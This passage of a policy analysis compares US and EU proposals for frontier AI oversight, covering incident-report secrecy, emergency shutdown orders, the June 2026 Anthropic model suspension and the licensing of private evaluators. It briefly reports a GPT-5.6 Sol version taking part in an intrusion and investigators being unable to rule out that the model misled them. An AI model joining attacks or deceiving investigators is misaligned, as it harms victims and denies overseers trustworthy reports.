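Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The July bill exempts assessment reports and their supporting materials from such requests, but not incident reports. The existing exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of an incident report, but officials would have to defend each refusal. The exemption for assessments may also be flawed, because since 2009 the Act has required any new law that creates an exemption to cite the specific paragraph that allows it, and the bill cites only the section as a whole. A court might overlook this, but Congress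 could easily fix it by adding the paragraph to the citation.

Copies held by state attorneys general are another weak point, because they are subject to state public-records laws, which vary. California's exemption, for example, covers only reports made under SB 53.

### Publishing a recipe or a weakness

Public reports let outsiders check the judgement of the company and the regulator. Independent experts can point out that a test was too easy, and customers can decide whether they trust the model. Keeping reports secret protects officials who ignored a warning. But a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would help others make one, and a full account of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, would show attackers what to type.

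These dangers call for different treatment because a jailbreak, unlike a pathogen, can be fixed. For a weakness, delaying publication is usually enough. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. A similar rule for AI would let a developer withhold details of a jailbreak while fixing it, then require publication. The July bill sets no expiry date for redactions, so a developer could keep a weakness out of the public copy years after repairing it.

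Any dangerous methods in a report have to stay secret, which is difficult. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended removing key methods from two papers on bird flu viruses that scientists had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its recommendation in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, partly because nobody had found a workable way to give the full methods only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers then appeared in full. AI regulators have an easier task, since only a few officials and evaluators need the dangerous details and the bill already gives them access.

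Developers can publish most of what the public needs without revealing dangerous instructions. They can report a model's score on a weapons test, the score of people without the model and the number of participants without describing the procedure. The ground for withholding information that is most open to abuse is the protection of "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could use it to hide that its safeguards failed in half of all attempts, arguing that the figure would encourage attackers. The figure might encourage them a little, but it doesn't tell them how to succeed, and without it legislators can hardly decide whether voluntary safeguards are enough.

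### What officials can do with a report

The mildest result under the July bill is corrective action, which an evaluator recommends and the developer carries out. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a finding, check a fix or follow up on a critical safety incident, but only for very large developers. If a smaller developer reports that thieves have copied its model, the Under Secretary cannot order an outside assessment under the bill. The only strong power left is an emergency order, which requires a much more serious danger.

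Section 8 gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, who must consult the Under Secretary but may overrule that advice. An order can stop all work on a model or only part of it, such as access by certain customers or use without a particular safeguard. It also applies to modified versions of the model and, unless the order is written to exclude them, to later models trained largely on its outputs.

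The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning the developer if the danger is too urgent for notice. Suppose the developer receives one on 1 March 2027. It has until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it does so on that day, the Secretary must rule by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. To keep the model shut down, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings.

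Courts cannot review the provisional order until a final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose its main product for six weeks before a judge looks at the evidence. The developer can shorten this a little by asking for a hearing on the first day. The ruling would then be due by 31 March, and the provisional order would lapse by 7 April. The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but also decides the case or appoints the officer who conducts the hearing.

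The standard for an order, "imminent catastrophic risk", is looser than it sounds. A catastrophic risk need only be a material chance of mass harm, and the bill defines an imminent one as "present or impending". A Secretary could argue that a model with a small but real chance of causing mass deaths next year presents that risk today. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle this by requiring a substantial likelihood of harm within a stated period.

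| Measure | Who decides | When the model stops |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody under the act | The act contains no power to stop a model |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk, or provisionally before that |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | On an order to slow or shut down, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials |
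| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | When Commerce has proved its case |
| MONITOR Act | The federal regulator | Before release, unless the regulator approves |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | On an emergency halt, or before a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | When the Commission requires a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

Anthropic's draft would make intervention much harder. Hashim reports that Commerce would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of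 leaving the model available.

A court protects companies from an official with a grudge and would force the government to show its evidence. But judges are poorly placed to decide from scratch how likely a model is to help build a weapon, and a developer could keep the model running while they learn the subject. A better compromise might let the Secretary act first and require a judge to review the order within a week or so. The July bill lets the Secretary act quickly but delays the judge's review for too long.

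Under MONITOR, the developer must obtain approval, so the government does not need to prove danger quickly. Hashim and colleagues point out that SAFE would go further in one respect by letting CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Reports would then affect what a company may build next as well as what it may sell.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

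The Commerce Department has already led a developer to withdraw two models by using export controls, without a statute written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

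Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the government's concern. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a jailbreak. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* relays an Axios report that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. By the end of June, Commerce had authorised release to certain trusted partners, and the administration lifted the controls at about the same time.

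Both advocates and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). The legal tool was poorly suited to the problem because the letter restricted access by nationality, while a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Export-control law also exempts most such decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action, so Anthropic had few ways to challenge the government's reasons.

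The order showed that the government can stop a model within a day. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could be just as fast, but the Secretary would have to describe the danger and state what would end the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days. Neither Congress nor the public was entitled to any of this in June. However, the public might learn little at first, because the July bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

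The bill probably would not prevent a repeat. It makes section 8 the only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any restriction imposed on that ground by another route. But an administration could write a second letter that cited foreign access and national security rather than catastrophic risk. To close this gap, Congress would have to make the bill cover restrictions imposed for any safety or security reason, and the executive branch would probably resist losing its export powers.

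The episode helps explain why Anthropic's draft relies on judges. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". The company had a fair complaint about its treatment in June, but its remedy would also make it harder to stop a competitor that really was about to cause a disaster.

### Release when the government misses its deadline

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would test each frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. This would protect companies from delays caused by understaffing or politics, but the government could lose its chance to stop a model because CAISI was too busy to test it in time.

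The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". For example, if five laboratories each release six models a year, CAISI has 30 to test. If it can test two at a time and each test takes a month, it can finish 24 a year, and at least six models will reach the public untested. In practice, more would go untested, because companies often release models within weeks of a competitor. A developer could also deliberately release a model in a crowded month to avoid testing.

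The United States tried release by default with chemicals. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency stepped in. Congress reversed the default in 2016, so the EPA now has to reach a decision first. This created a backlog of reviews. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency had typically completed fewer than one in ten within 90 days. A similar backlog for AI would be expensive, because a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months.

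Both defaults therefore depend on the agency having enough staff. If CAISI could test every model on time, it would hardly matter which default Congress chose. That is a realistic goal, since there are only about five laboratories to cover. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. OpenAI's blueprint also relies on liability for severe harm as a backstop, but the institute notes that the blueprint states this only as a principle. Until that principle becomes a workable rule, a company that releases an untested model would face uncertain consequences.

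When testing runs late, the law could allow a limited group of vetted customers access to the model until CAISI finishes, much as Commerce did for Anthropic's trusted partners in June.

### One event, several governments

Reporting one theft to five governments would burden a developer with more than paperwork. During the worst week of the incident, its lawyers would have to check that the five reports agreed, and officials from all five governments would be calling the same few engineers.

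California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then comply with California law by following the federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require California to receive a copy of the report. This removes duplicate paperwork but keeps the state's law in place, so it would apply again if Congress repealed or weakened the federal rule. Congress could improve on this arrangement with one federal form that goes automatically to every state with a reporting law.

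Sending reports to more than one office is useful because any one office may misjudge a report, lack the staff to read it or prefer not to annoy an important local employer. With only one recipient, one misjudgement could end the matter. California's emergency office and its attorney general, for example, reached very different views of how serious the Hugging Face intrusion was.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

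Preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law, would remove most of the duplication. In the June 2026 draft, it lasted three years and covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call reported that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and a California law on publishing summaries of training data would also be displaced. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

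Supporters wanted a single set of rules for a national industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reported. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging three closely related frontier laws that apply to a few very large companies.

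Opponents replied that the draft would remove existing protections. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". In a letter reported by Broadband Breakfast, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause in court to challenge other state measures. The three-year limit meant that Congress would have to revisit the question, but three years is a long time in AI, and states would have spent it unable to respond to dangers that nobody had foreseen in 2026.

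The July bill's bar covers only transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but it has no end date. It leaves generally applicable laws in place, so California could probably still bring its nuisance suit against OpenAI. The bar applies to "new substantive obligations", and it is unclear whether that includes obligations under existing state laws. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at the three existing state laws, but the LessWrong post on the implementing office describes it as stopping states from passing new ones. A court would have to decide whether California could continue to enforce SB 53.

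The July clause also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's own duties begin at 10^26 operations. A laboratory that trained a dangerous biological model with less computing power would not have to send the federal government incident reports, and no state could require them. The bar also has no delayed start. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, states would lose their reporting rules that day, but the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open the federal channel.

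Trahan's November revision, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place. States could keep experimenting, and a developer that wanted uniform rules could follow the strictest. Industry objects that the strictest state would end up governing the whole country. The objection has some force, since a developer cannot easily train one model for New York and another for Texas, but it is weaker for reporting duties, because an extra report doesn't change the model.

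A floor also needs someone to decide which laws are above it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises this question, and Trahan has not yet released bill text that might answer it. Suppose a state gives developers 15 days to report but covers dangerous test results, while federal law gives them 72 hours and covers only incidents. A court that compared the laws as a whole could reasonably find the state law above or below the floor. If the court compared them clause by clause, the state would keep its broader trigger but lose its slower deadline. This approach seems closest to the purpose of a floor.

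The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state laws. Jung (2026), writing for the technology policy group TechFreedom in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, concludes that displacing state laws will take a bipartisan deal in Congress.

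The November elections made Congress less likely to cap state requirements at the federal standard. Democrats will control Congress, and Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, would reject a bill with such a cap. Democrats also took full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues think that states may now move faster than Congress. So for the next year or two, developers can expect to send reports to more recipients.

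## Deciding who may evaluate and how they are recognised

A government that wants more than the developer's own account of a model has to decide whose evaluation it will accept. Some legislators would let a developer hire any competent auditor, others want government staff working inside the company, and most existing proposals fall between the two.

### How far the state gets involved

Illinois gives developers the most control over who evaluates them. Large developers there must undergo a yearly independent compliance audit from 2028, as Jonathan Tam explains in *United States*, a guide for the law firm Baker McKenzie, and they choose the auditor. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does the same for its middle tier. This lets audits start quickly because nobody has to wait for a licensing office, but officials have little except the auditor's report to help them judge how good the auditor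 was.

Anthropic's draft bill adds a registration step in which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a developer and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A register gives officials a list of evaluators, but it is proof of their competence only if someone vets them before adding them.

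In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes has proposed accreditation, in which a public office checks evaluators' competence before they can do the work. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would require a yearly report from an outside verifier. Until the end of 2028, a developer could choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. The office that administers the RAISE Act would have to write accreditation rules by 1 July 2028, and only accredited verifiers could do the work from 1 January 2029. Accredited verifiers would need staff who understand corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. Starting with unaccredited verifiers is sensible because the office could read their audits before deciding what to require. The bill went to committee in May 2026, and Gounardes will have to reintroduce it if the legislature does not pass it by the end of the year.

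California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a second law that creates a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify IVOs by 1 January 2028, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The state committed to certifying evaluators before it had settled what a good evaluation consists of. Newsom asked experts to advise by November whether California should set standards for an adequate audit, and whether it should require evaluators inside the leading companies.

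The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* requires a joint commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether an IVO framework is feasible, what measurable indicators of risk exist and what the scheme would cost. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider whether a state agency could license the evaluators. The commission's remit covers personal injury and property damage from AI in general, so a Virginian IVO might spend more time on ordinary products than on frontier models.

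The European Union appoints individual experts. Its scientific panel began on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, at least 80 per cent of them from the EU and closely associated countries, TNW reports. The panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that presents a concrete risk at EU level, which can lead to a formal investigation. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. Developers can't choose or dismiss these experts. But the experts don't examine every model on a schedule, so they may miss a dangerous model that nobody suspects.

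The SAFE draft, which its sponsors published on 2 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would use the government's own evaluators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations its own resident inspectors at American power plants, and moves them on after a maximum of seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Those inspectors can rely on decades of technical rules, but SAFE's evaluators would have to wait for the government to write its first safety standards for frontier models.

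### Which laws ask whether the safeguards are good enough

Recognition of an evaluator means little unless the reader knows what the evaluator has to judge. Most of the laws and bills that require the least state involvement mandate only a compliance audit.

| Recognition | Law or bill | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
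| None | FRONTIER Act, July text, middle tier | Compliance, including internal controls |
| Registration | Anthropic's draft | The developer and its models, including any imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Accreditation | New York S. 10373 | Compliance, plus the developer's redactions and public statements |
| Certification | California SB 813 | Frontier models; the state has yet to settle what an adequate audit is |
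| Licensing | FRONTIER Act, July text, top tier | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
| IVOs under a federal regulator | MONITOR Act | Models that need approval before release |
| Appointment by the regulator | EU scientific panel | Risks from particular models |
| Government employment | SAFE draft | Whether models meet government safety standards |

A compliance audit would cover more under New York's bill than under the others. The verifier would check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether the developer's statements to the public and officials matched the verifier's findings. The verifier would also identify where the framework needs more "clarity and detail", though only to make compliance easier to check.

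Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act's use of both compliance audits and adequacy assessments. He argues that an adequacy assessment takes far more work than a compliance audit, so only the companies that pose the most risk should have to pay for one. That is reasonable as long as companies with higher spending and revenue also pose more risk, but a mid-sized developer with an unusually capable model would get only the audit.

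Compliance audits also give developers a reason to make vague promises, because the developer here writes the document it is audited against. If it promises to test for biological risk "as appropriate", an auditor can hardly find a breach. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment simply to meet a legal requirement.

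### How the FRONTIER Act would license an evaluator

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text requires an applicant for an IVO licence to submit a plan. The plan must set out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant would use;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer took it;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
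- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who would do the assessing.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. Panels of experts on particular risks, such as biological weapons, can advise on whether to issue or revoke a licence.

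Nobody could honestly meet the second test if it were read literally. An evaluator can find a weakness and recommend a repair, but it cannot make the developer carry it out, and no known test can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The Under Secretary will probably have to read "ensure" as something like "give good grounds for believing". It would be safer for Congress to put that wording in the law, because a rejected applicant or a hostile competitor could challenge a licence based on an impossible finding.

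The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. The IVO remains fully responsible for the report, and the subcontractor has all the same duties for its share of the work, including those on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A large professional firm could hold the licence and run the project while a small laboratory of biologists tested for weapons risk. Subcontracting is probably the quickest way to assemble the necessary range of skills, but it makes the licence a weaker signal, since the people doing the hardest testing may work for an organisation that the Under Secretary knows only from the IVO's plan.

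The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
- a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
- models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation;
- new technology makes its methods obsolete;
- it fails to comply with its duties under the bill's verification section.

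An IVO can defend itself when a model it verified turns out to be unsafe by showing that it identified the problem in a report and recommended adequate corrective action, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame. The defence is fair, but it encourages a cautious IVO to list every weakness it can think of and attach a recommendation to each, leaving officials to guess which findings it considers urgent.

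The final ground for revocation does not require the breach to be serious. As written, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence for filing a supplemental report on the eighth day instead of the seventh. In practice an official would avoid making the formal finding, so the scheme's most severe penalty would depend on discretion that the text does not explicitly grant. The regulations can provide for corrective action as well as loss of a licence, which may give the Under Secretary a milder option.

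### Whether revocation can discipline evaluators

Revocation must be the main check on IVOs because the bill shields them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model is immune from claims for losses that result if a catastrophic risk of that model materialises. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury, where victims or their representatives must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

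The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Under that definition, the defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh benefit, so gross carelessness is not enough. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's guidance cannot, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. Victims also cannot obtain an IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

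Two consequences seem hard to defend. If an AI-run cyberattack destroyed $2 billion of a power company's equipment without injuring anyone, the company could not sue the IVO, even for deliberate fraud. And because immunity depends on whether the IVO was licensed at the time of the assessment, an IVO that obtained its licence with a misleading plan would keep its immunity for earlier assessments even after the Under Secretary revoked the licence.

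Subcontractors may be worse off. The bill says that a subcontractor stands "in the place of" the IVO, but the sentence goes on to list obligations, and the immunity clause covers only a licensed IVO. A small laboratory could therefore decide that the work is too risky to accept.

There is a good argument for some protection from liability. An evaluator might earn a few million dollars from a contract and face claims for a hundred times that, and few insurers would cover a risk that nobody can price. Even under full liability, a small firm would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. But Congress could cap liability instead of removing it. German law, for instance, limits what a company can recover from its financial auditor for ordinary negligence. A cap of several years' fees would give an IVO's partners a personal reason to be careful and still leave the risk insurable.

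Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that revocation will supply that discipline, because the government can remove a verifier whose work proves unsound. Losing its licence would close a firm that has no other business. But catastrophes are rare. Suppose an IVO has two clients and its careless work leaves each with a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year. On average, it would collect fees for about 50 years before the first disaster.

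The Under Secretary therefore needs to find bad work before it causes harm, and could use the power to order extra assessments to do so. If a second IVO repeated part of a few randomly chosen assessments each year, an evaluator that did bad work would have a real chance of being caught within a year or two. The bill permits these repeat assessments but does not require them.

A shortage of IVOs could still make the threat of revocation empty. Suppose three IVOs serve five companies and the Under Secretary revokes the licence of one with two clients. Those two clients must by law retain a licensed IVO or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the bill's verification section gives them no grace period to find a replacement. The other two IVOs may have no spare staff. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when they chose not to indict the accounting firm KPMG over illegal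 tax shelters, partly because its collapse would have left only three big audit firms. An Under Secretary with only three IVOs would probably be just as reluctant to revoke a licence.

### When assessments would start

The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment. Very large developers must retain an IVO within a year of the first licence. The bill sets no deadline for granting that licence, so nobody can calculate a start date from the text. The table below assumes that Congress enacts both FRONTIER and SAFE on 1 March 2027 and that the first FRONTIER licence comes six months after the rules.

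| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors |
| 28 August 2027 | FRONTIER licensing rules due |
| 1 January 2028 | California must have certified IVOs under SB 813 |
| 28 February 2028 | First FRONTIER licence, on the six-month assumption |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have retained FRONTIER compliance auditors |
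| 1 September 2028 | Most SAFE measures begin, 18 months after enactment |
| 1 January 2029 | New York requires accredited verifiers, if S. 10373 becomes law |
| 28 February 2029 | Very large developers must have retained an IVO under FRONTIER |
| 28 August 2029 | First regular IVO report due, if the six months run from that date |

Hashim and colleagues call 18 months a very long wait and treat it as SAFE's biggest problem. But on these assumptions, SAFE's evaluators would start six months before a very large developer had to retain an IVO under FRONTIER, and the first IVO report might arrive two and a half years after enactment. The comparison depends on the government hiring its own evaluators in time, which is far from certain.

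The first licence may take longer than six months. When the EU tightened its rules for private bodies that certify medical devices, applications opened in November 2017 and the first approval came in January 2019, about 14 months later. If the first licence took that long, the first regular IVO report would be due in late April 2030.

The start date also depends on the first licence going to an IVO "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the first IVO had room for only one client, the one-year period would still begin for every very large developer, and all but one would need the Under Secretary to license more firms in time. Conversely, if a hostile or understaffed office licensed nobody, the duty would never begin.

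Congress could correct both faults by setting a date after which CAISI would do the assessment for any company that had been unable to hire an IVO. California's fixed date for certification avoids the open-ended wait but does not guarantee that there will be qualified applicants.

### The argument for competing private verifiers

The idea of licensing private evaluators predates the current bills. King recounts that in April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Hadfield argues that legislators cannot rewrite technical rules every few months and that governments struggle to hire people who understand the newest models, whereas a private body can change its tests quickly and pay market salaries.

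Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, proposed a version in 2025 that relied more on incentives. Developers could volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies and would receive protection from some lawsuits in return. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which supports the FRONTIER Act. Unlike his plan, the July bill makes assessment compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the evaluators.

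Fathom has turned these ideas into legislation. In February 2026 it held a workshop in Paris, where Hadfield gave the keynote. Its account of the workshop, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, argues that competition between verifiers would drive a "race to the top". Participants criticised tests that use a handful of prompts, because real failures may emerge only after hundreds of turns of conversation. Verifiers would have a reason to develop better tests if they could sell them. Fathom considers the July bill unfinished and wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

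The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet and a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to develop them. This is a good reason to pay for research but a weaker reason to start licensing, because the Under Secretary cannot easily tell which applicant's testing plan is adequate if nobody can tell when a model has had enough testing.

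Competition also improves a service only in ways that the customer values. King expects developers to avoid a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Since the July bill lets developers choose their verifier, they might also avoid one with a reputation for finding serious problems. The public would most want a strict verifier, but it is not the customer. So the race to the top depends on the licensing office being willing and able to turn lenient firms away.

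### The argument for public testing

Those who want the government to do the testing point to this weakness, since a public evaluator has no clients to lose. It can also hold classified information, which matters for weapons tests because the people who know most about pathogens and nuclear designs often cannot share the details with a private firm. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would place testing in the Department of Energy and make it compulsory for any developer above a computing threshold. The department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has the security clearances and very large computers.

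Public testing has its own risks. A government agency is a monopoly, so no competitor will expose a poor test for deception. Presidents can also put pressure on the agency. Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models in June 2026 without learning the government's specific concern, has reason to worry about an evaluator who answers to the same officials. Hiring experienced researchers is also difficult, because AI companies offer them many times a federal salary.

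King suggests that CAISI develop shared methods and private IVOs apply them. Under the sponsors' earlier draft, CAISI would have administered the licensing of IVOs, with $100 million a year authorised for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill moved licensing to the new Under Secretary, who has no existing testing staff. Returning licensing to CAISI would be an improvement whichever side is right about private verifiers, because an office that runs its own tests is much better able to recognise a bad verifier.

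### How many capable evaluators there are

There is no official count of organisations able to assess a frontier model, but the available evidence suggests there are very few. The Washington Examiner op-ed, which favours licensing, says the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Fathom concedes that the market for independent assurance "has not yet materialized at scale". Its participants blamed weak industry demand and investors' reluctance to fund a business that has not shown it can grow.

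METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how stretched even a leading evaluator can be. TNW reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. They used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the effort a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. An IVO would have more time and a contract, but it would have to monitor a whole company continuously and would face the same shortage of people who can check the AI's analysis.

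The range of skills needed makes the shortage worse. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues recommend that evaluators draw on specialists in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and that they examine a company's internal incentives as well as its models. Few people who can judge whether a model helps someone culture a virus also know how to audit a board committee.

Mandatory assessments would create demand for evaluators, but perhaps not enough for real competition. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier contains roughly five companies, which would need ten regular reports a year at one every six months. If an IVO needed two clients to cover its costs, the federal market could support only two IVOs. Participants in Fathom's workshop described a potential industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but most of that business would have to come from companies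 that use AI. Testing a bank's chatbot does little to prepare an evaluator to judge whether an unreleased model could escape its developer's control.

A licence can also keep new firms out. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen's group warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established firms from competitors. Large accounting and consulting firms could fund a long application and hire the specialists later, while a twelve-person laboratory with better tests might not apply.

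Legislators can acknowledge a shortage of evaluators in two ways. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a signatory from using outside evaluators if it searches early and cannot find qualified ones, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The July bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and the barriers to entry. The first report would be due a year after enactment, which on the timetable above is within days of the first licence, so it could contain little evidence of how well the market works.

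### Electrical testing and breast implants

The United States has relied on recognised private testers for workplace equipment since 1988. Before that, federal safety rules named only two private laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then began recognising any laboratory that could show it had the equipment, staff and procedures to test products and was independent of the companies that make and use them. About 20 Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories now operate. A manufacturer pays one of them to test a product, such as a circuit breaker, against a published safety standard. The laboratory then visits the factory to check that later units match the one it tested.

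OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular test standards and sites. A frontier AI law could do the same by licensing one organisation for cyber risk, another for biological risk and a third for company governance. Small specialists could then hold their own licences, with the scrutiny and legal protection that go with them, rather than having to work under a large firm's. The July bill assesses applicants on a plan for the whole job, so licensing by specialism would need an amendment or a generous reading.

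The rest of the American system is harder to copy. Two competent laboratories testing whether a circuit breaker cuts the current within the required time will get the same answer. Published standards also limit the harm from competition, because a lenient laboratory has to depart from a written test to pass a bad product, whereas an IVO would write much of its own test.

European regulation of medical devices shows what can happen when recognised evaluators have more freedom. National authorities designate private organisations called notified bodies, and a manufacturer picks one to certify its riskier products. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between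 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a Paris appeal court upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Under the July bill's immunity clause, victims of an AI catastrophe could not bring a similar claim against an IVO.

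Notified bodies also competed for customers across Europe. In 2012 undercover journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same faults as one already recalled, and kept looking until they found a properly designated notified body that was prepared to approve it.

The EU responded by requiring unannounced inspections and making designation much stricter, with assessors from the Commission and other countries checking each national authority's decision. This raised standards but reduced the number of bodies that could certify devices, from more than 50 under the old rules to about 20 when the new regulation took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers had to wait for certificates, and in 2023 the EU extended its transition deadlines by several years to keep existing devices on the market.

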